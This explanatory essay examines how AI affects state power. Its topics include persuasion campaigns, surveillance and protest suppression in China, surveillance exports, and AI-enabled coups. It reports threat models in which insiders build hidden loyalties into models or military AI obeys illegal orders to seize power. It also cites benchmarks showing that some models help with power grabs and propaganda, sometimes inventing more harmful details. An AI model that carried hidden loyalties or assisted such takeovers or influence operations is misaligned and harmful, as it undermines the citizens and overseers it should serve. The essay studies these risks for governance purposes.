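
*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as how they answer a survey.

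AI that is good at persuasion could help a health ministry encourage vaccination or help a hostile state discourage it. Which of them gains more depends partly on what each is willing to do. A foreign intelligence service can run thousands of fake accounts and tell each reader a different lie. A democratic government that did the same to its own citizens would damage the democracy it was supposed to protect. If it tried to block persuasion as it blocks computer viruses, it would soon be censoring legitimate opinions.

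A persuasion campaign usually has to change many minds, while opponents, journalists and friends argue back. If rival parties use equally persuasive AI, much of the effect could cancel out, whereas the effects of two viruses released by opposing sides are less likely to. The danger is greatest in close contests. In a two-candidate election, moving one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other changes the margin by one percentage point.

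The remedies for online manipulation are also crude. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in late 2024 amid concerns about such manipulation, and people still dispute how much it changed the vote. AI could help officials detect coordinated accounts earlier and give voters quick, reliable fact-checking, but it can't make voters check a claim they like.

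### Are malicious people too rare to matter?

In response to the worry about misuse, 80,000 Hours guesses that people with genuinely malicious intentions aren't that common, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, failing to foresee the consequences or missing a better deal. Its examples are companies that pollute rivers and governments that start unnecessary wars. It argues that tools that help everyone understand the world and cooperate should therefore prevent more harm than they cause.

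Even if most harmful decisions are mistakes rather than malicious acts, AI tools could increase the total damage, because some decisions do more damage than others. Suppose 95 of every 100 harmful decisions are mistakes and five are malicious, and that AI tools prevent a fifth of the damage from mistakes but make malicious acts 50 per cent more damaging. If every decision initially does equal damage, the total falls by 16.5 per cent. If the five malicious decisions initially account for half the damage, the total rises by 15 per cent.

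Harms that need only one actor are the hardest case. Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's article on his blog, argues that some despairing individuals and doomsday cults already have the will to destroy civilisation and lack only the means. Suppose 1,000 people in the world, about one in eight million, want to cause mass death, and one in 1,000 of them has the skill to try. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts will very probably stop that one person. If AI gives the skill to one in ten, 100 people can try, and the chance of stopping all of them falls to 37 per cent, even though no more people want mass death than before.

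This objection mostly doesn't apply to the tools 80,000 Hours has in mind. Fact-checkers and forecasting systems don't teach anyone to make a virus, and a negotiation tool is of little use to someone who wants to kill the other parties. The organisation also says its reply is a generalisation and that developers should weigh each tool's risks. That reply is a much weaker defence of releasing a general model that can do both an official's forecasting and a terrorist's research.

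Two safety goals also conflict over who should have access to AI. 80,000 Hours wants decision-making tools to be widely available, so that no single group can use them to gain power over everyone else, while Glasswing reduced a different danger by restricting access to a model. Anthropic now gives people the results of code scans without giving them the model, which eases the conflict for software flaws. But this approach leaves the company that runs the model, and any government that can give it orders, with abilities that others can't check.

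## When the stronger state is itself the danger

A government that stayed ahead of every hacker and terrorist could still turn its new abilities on its own citizens. Software that finds benefit fraud by linking bank and tax records could also find everyone who gave money to an opposition party. An analyst who uses AI to count trucks at a missile base could also use it to count people at a rally. Anyone who expects AI to make the state much better at catching criminals therefore needs a reason to think it won't also help the state track down its critics.

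In the earlier four-condition example, the observer put the chance that officials would use working tools for public ends at 0.7. At that probability, adopting the tools leaves the public worse off on average if abuse does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as proper use does good. That is quite possible, since a government that uses AI to entrench itself might stay in power for decades, while a faster permit office saves people a few weeks.

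### The narrow corridor

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the narrow corridor, liberty needs both a strong state and a society strong enough to resist it. A gain in state capacity need not be dangerous if society grows stronger too. Bullock and colleagues give the example of industrialisation, which made mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress. Democratic governments responded with social security and collective bargaining. AI could instead weaken society, because strikes put little pressure on employers who don't need the strikers' labour.

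A country can leave the corridor when the state overpowers society, an outcome Bullock and colleagues call the "despotic Leviathan". Governments can regulate only what they can observe, and nobody watches most camera footage unless someone reports a crime. AI could watch all of it continuously. Cheaper monitoring would let the state enforce existing laws more strictly and watch things it now ignores.

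Strict enforcement can be oppressive even when the law stays the same. In 2022, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, a habit the software had learned from human drivers. Suppose a driver does this 200 times a year and the fine is $100. If the police catch one offence in 1,000, the driver pays an average of $20 a year, but if cameras catch every one, the bill is $20,000. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, because perfect enforcement would expose badly written laws and put pressure on legislators to fix them. But a government with a complete record of everyone's offences could also keep the law and enforce it only against people it dislikes.

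The main concern is that AI would centralise control. When software replaces thousands of caseworkers, the few people who direct the software make decisions that used to be spread across an agency.

A state can also leave the corridor by becoming an "absent Leviathan", weakened by private use of AI. Firms and individuals might adopt AI faster than the government and use it to build financial structures or false identities that officials can't untangle. New organisations run largely by AI agents might also outcompete older institutions. If the government can't trace income, it can't collect the taxes that fund the services on which its public support depends.

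Preventing one of these outcomes can make the other more likely. Strong encryption, for example, protects both dissidents and money launderers from the police. Bullock and colleagues therefore want privacy technology combined with legal powers to break privacy in narrowly defined circumstances. They also propose AI systems whose reasoning outsiders can examine, new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, and exercises that test how institutions would cope with much more capable AI. In the shorter article for ARI, Bullock adds that officials must receive an explanation of an algorithm's recommendations and formally approve any high-stakes decision.

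These principles are sensible but leave the details open. For example, an official who has to approve 500 recommendations a day is a very weak safeguard. The proposals also mostly ask governments to restrain themselves, and the most dangerous governments are the least likely to do so.

### Rulers who need fewer people to obey them

A ruler needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to arrest protesters and collect taxes, and some of them may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the leadership replaced him and sent in the army.

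AI could weaken this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. Heads of government could have military AI systems built to obey them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the government and army later adopt. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a seizure of power, hack opponents or design weapons.

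Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 12 per cent. If AI reduces the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to 73 per cent. With fewer participants, there are also fewer people who might warn a journalist or a judge. Officials can also resist without openly refusing, as some Pentagon staff did when they were deliberately slow to remove Claude.

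Refusals aren't independent, because an officer who expects others to refuse is more willing to do so. The dependence is much stronger with AI. Twenty copies of the same model will nearly always make the same choice, so they amount to a single check. If that model reliably refused illegal orders, it might protect a democracy better than 20 nervous commanders could, but if it obeyed them, there would be no one else to refuse.

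The theory shows that automating security forces gives whoever sets the AI's instructions a decision that thousands of people used to share, but it doesn't show that this must favour tyrants. Relying on soldiers is also dangerous, since armies have overthrown many elected governments. AI that followed the law could make such coups harder by reducing what disloyal generals controlled.

The argument is still mostly theoretical. Current systems can't replace riot police, and people have to maintain the machines. But researchers have studied a less extreme version of this change, in which police use AI to control protests with fewer officers.

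### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms.

A rise in local unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation) led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases increased only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than anticipating it.

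It is harder to find out whether the technology works, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether people in a particular city protest too. The researchers therefore checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in cities whose police already had more AI.

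An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools made a clear difference. The result for hospitals and schools makes it less likely that the police AI was merely a sign of a well-run city.

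The size of the effect is uncertain. The version with the most controls gives an estimated reduction of 28 per cent, but the plausible range is about 2 to 54 per cent. Unlike the weather, the purchases aren't random, so some other difference between cities could explain part of the result. The researchers also caution that China's political stability doesn't yet depend mainly on AI.

Two other findings bear on the fear of AI-enabled coups. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These forces are still far from being able to operate without human consent, but the change moves them in that direction. The purchases also helped the AI industry grow. Firms produced about 49 per cent more software products within two years of their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, and were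 three times as likely to start exporting.

Surveillance on this scale hasn't ended protest. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising. In 2022, anger at COVID-19 lockdowns grew into nationwide protests that openly criticised the central leadership. Surveillance can make organising riskier, but it doesn't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land.

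The two findings are compatible. If grievances would have raised protests by 50 per cent and AI prevented a quarter of them, the total would still rise by 12.5 per cent. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. They also note that the Chinese system still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, so even the most advanced surveillance state needs the willing cooperation of many people.

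### Surveillance for sale

Carrozza and colleagues think AI matters more in countries that are becoming less democratic but lack China's network of local informants and officials. Their governments couldn't have built the Chinese system from scratch, but they can now buy parts of it ready-made. Once a government has connected cameras to a national identity database, a later, better government may find them hard to remove.

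The trade figures fit this account. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, especially from China and especially after unrest. These imports coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. That doesn't prove the imports caused the decline, because a government that was already becoming more repressive would also want surveillance AI. An earlier version of the paper adds that the same countries aren't especially likely to buy AI from the US or other advanced technology from China, which suggests that they want surveillance in particular, not just cheap Chinese goods.

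According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. The total shows strong demand, but it doesn't measure how well the systems work or how often police use them against political opponents rather than thieves.

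Elected governments buy these systems too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance under any type of regime. The Human Rights Foundation reports that police in India have used vans with 360-degree cameras to scan crowds of demonstrators and match their faces against police databases.

### Can AI strengthen the institutions that check the state?

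Two court cases in India seek to have that scanning declared unconstitutional and the data destroyed. They illustrate a common reply to these worries, that a free country has institutions to restrain its police and AI can help those institutions too. An auditor could examine every payment instead of a sample, a journalist could search a million leaked documents, and a small parliamentary committee could check a ministry's calculations overnight.

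Bullock and colleagues expect large gains in auditing and oversight, but they argue for this rather than test it. Earlier scandals do suggest room for improvement. Australia's royal commission and the Dutch data protection authority exposed serious abuses only after people had been receiving false debt notices or accusations of fraud for years. Faster analysis of complaints might have revealed the abuses sooner.

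*From risk to revolution* (Krasodomski, 2023) describes vTaiwan, a platform that gives citizens more influence over legislation by letting them discuss proposed laws with academics and politicians. Its tools include Pol.is, which uses machine learning, and the discussions have led to changes in the law on Uber and on sharing intimate images without consent. But most democracies haven't adopted such methods, and consultation tools depend on a government willing to listen.

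Better tools also can't keep an overseer from being fired. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders note that the Trump administration fired independent inspectors general while DOGE was avoiding or ignoring transparency and privacy rules. AI can strengthen a court or audit office that is already strong, but only if that body can get the records and the government has to obey its decisions.

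### Models that refuse

Developers could also train AI to refuse, as the soldiers in Moscow did. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refuse to help users gain power or take it from others.

| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
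| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Other requests that models tend to refuse | 20.3% |

Models evidently treat taking power from a society as more serious than taking it from one person, but on average they still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. An ideal model wouldn't refuse every request, because some are legitimate, such as trying to win a licence that a competitor holds. The requests also didn't specify an illegal method, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the test doesn't show what a model would do if a president ordered it to arrest the opposition.

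The differences between models are more worrying, because a ruler needs only one capable model that obeys. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 per cent for the most compliant model to 35.2 per cent for the strictest. Tests on propaganda had similar results. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers on tasks based on real campaigns by authoritarian states to influence opinion abroad. Most helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claims more harmful.

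A state can also divide a repressive project into pieces that look harmless. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that classifying text, mapping social networks and writing code are ordinary uses of a chatbot and also components of state surveillance. It cites accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a social-media monitoring tool and draft promotional material for it. According to that material, the tool's findings would go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests overseas. OpenAI banned the accounts, which it could do only because they used its service. Nobody outside a state can cut off its access to an open-weight model running on its own computers.

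A model's refusals can even serve the state. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Their refusals depended more on whether a request would help people act together than on whether it criticised the government, and they often refused to help even with peaceful rallies in the government's support. Training a model to obey the law protects people only as well as the law does. Chinese rules, for example, require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, although the study can't tell whether those rules caused the pattern.

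Refusal also gives power to whoever decides what the model refuses. When Anthropic wouldn't let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, so one company's refusal was a weak check. If every supplier had refused, private companies would have had a veto over an elected government. It would be safer for legislators to set the limits in public and for independent testers to check that every model the security services use follows them, though the testers would also need to look for hidden loyalties.

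### Spreading access

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no small group have sole use of the most capable systems. Parliaments, courts, opposition parties and watchdogs could have the same models as the executive, and any sensitive use could require approval from several people. Giving a few hundred trusted institutions access to a model would carry much less risk of misuse than releasing it publicly.

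The best downloadable models are only months behind the closed ones, so a newspaper or an opposition party can already run a capable system that its government doesn't control. But the Chinese results suggest that equal access to models wouldn't produce equal power. Facial recognition worked best where the police also had good cameras, and an opposition party has no cameras, tax records or power of arrest. A parliament might gain more from the right to read a log of everything the police ask their AI than from having its own model.

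### Which uses are easiest to turn against citizens

Of the five ways AI could strengthen government, monitoring is the easiest to abuse. A system that tracks suspected smugglers can also track journalists if given a different list of names, and the evidence from China suggests that such systems do suppress protest. Administrative speed is the next easiest to abuse, because it lets a government carry out a bad policy before anyone can stop it, as happened with Robodebt, and with fewer officials who might object.

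The danger of forecasting depends on what is being predicted. Predicting who will join a demonstration helps the police stop people from attending, whereas predicting next winter's flu poses no such threat. Forecasts about individuals require data about them, so limits on personal data can restrict these forecasts while leaving flu forecasts mostly unaffected. Policy analysis is harder to abuse because it doesn't coerce anyone by itself and outsiders can check its reasoning, though a leader could also ask for advice on how to stay in power.

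Verification between states is the hardest capacity to turn against citizens, at least when it relies on an AI inspector. The inspected government has agreed to the inspection and knows what the inspector may reveal. But citizens would have neither protection if their own government used the inspector on their files.
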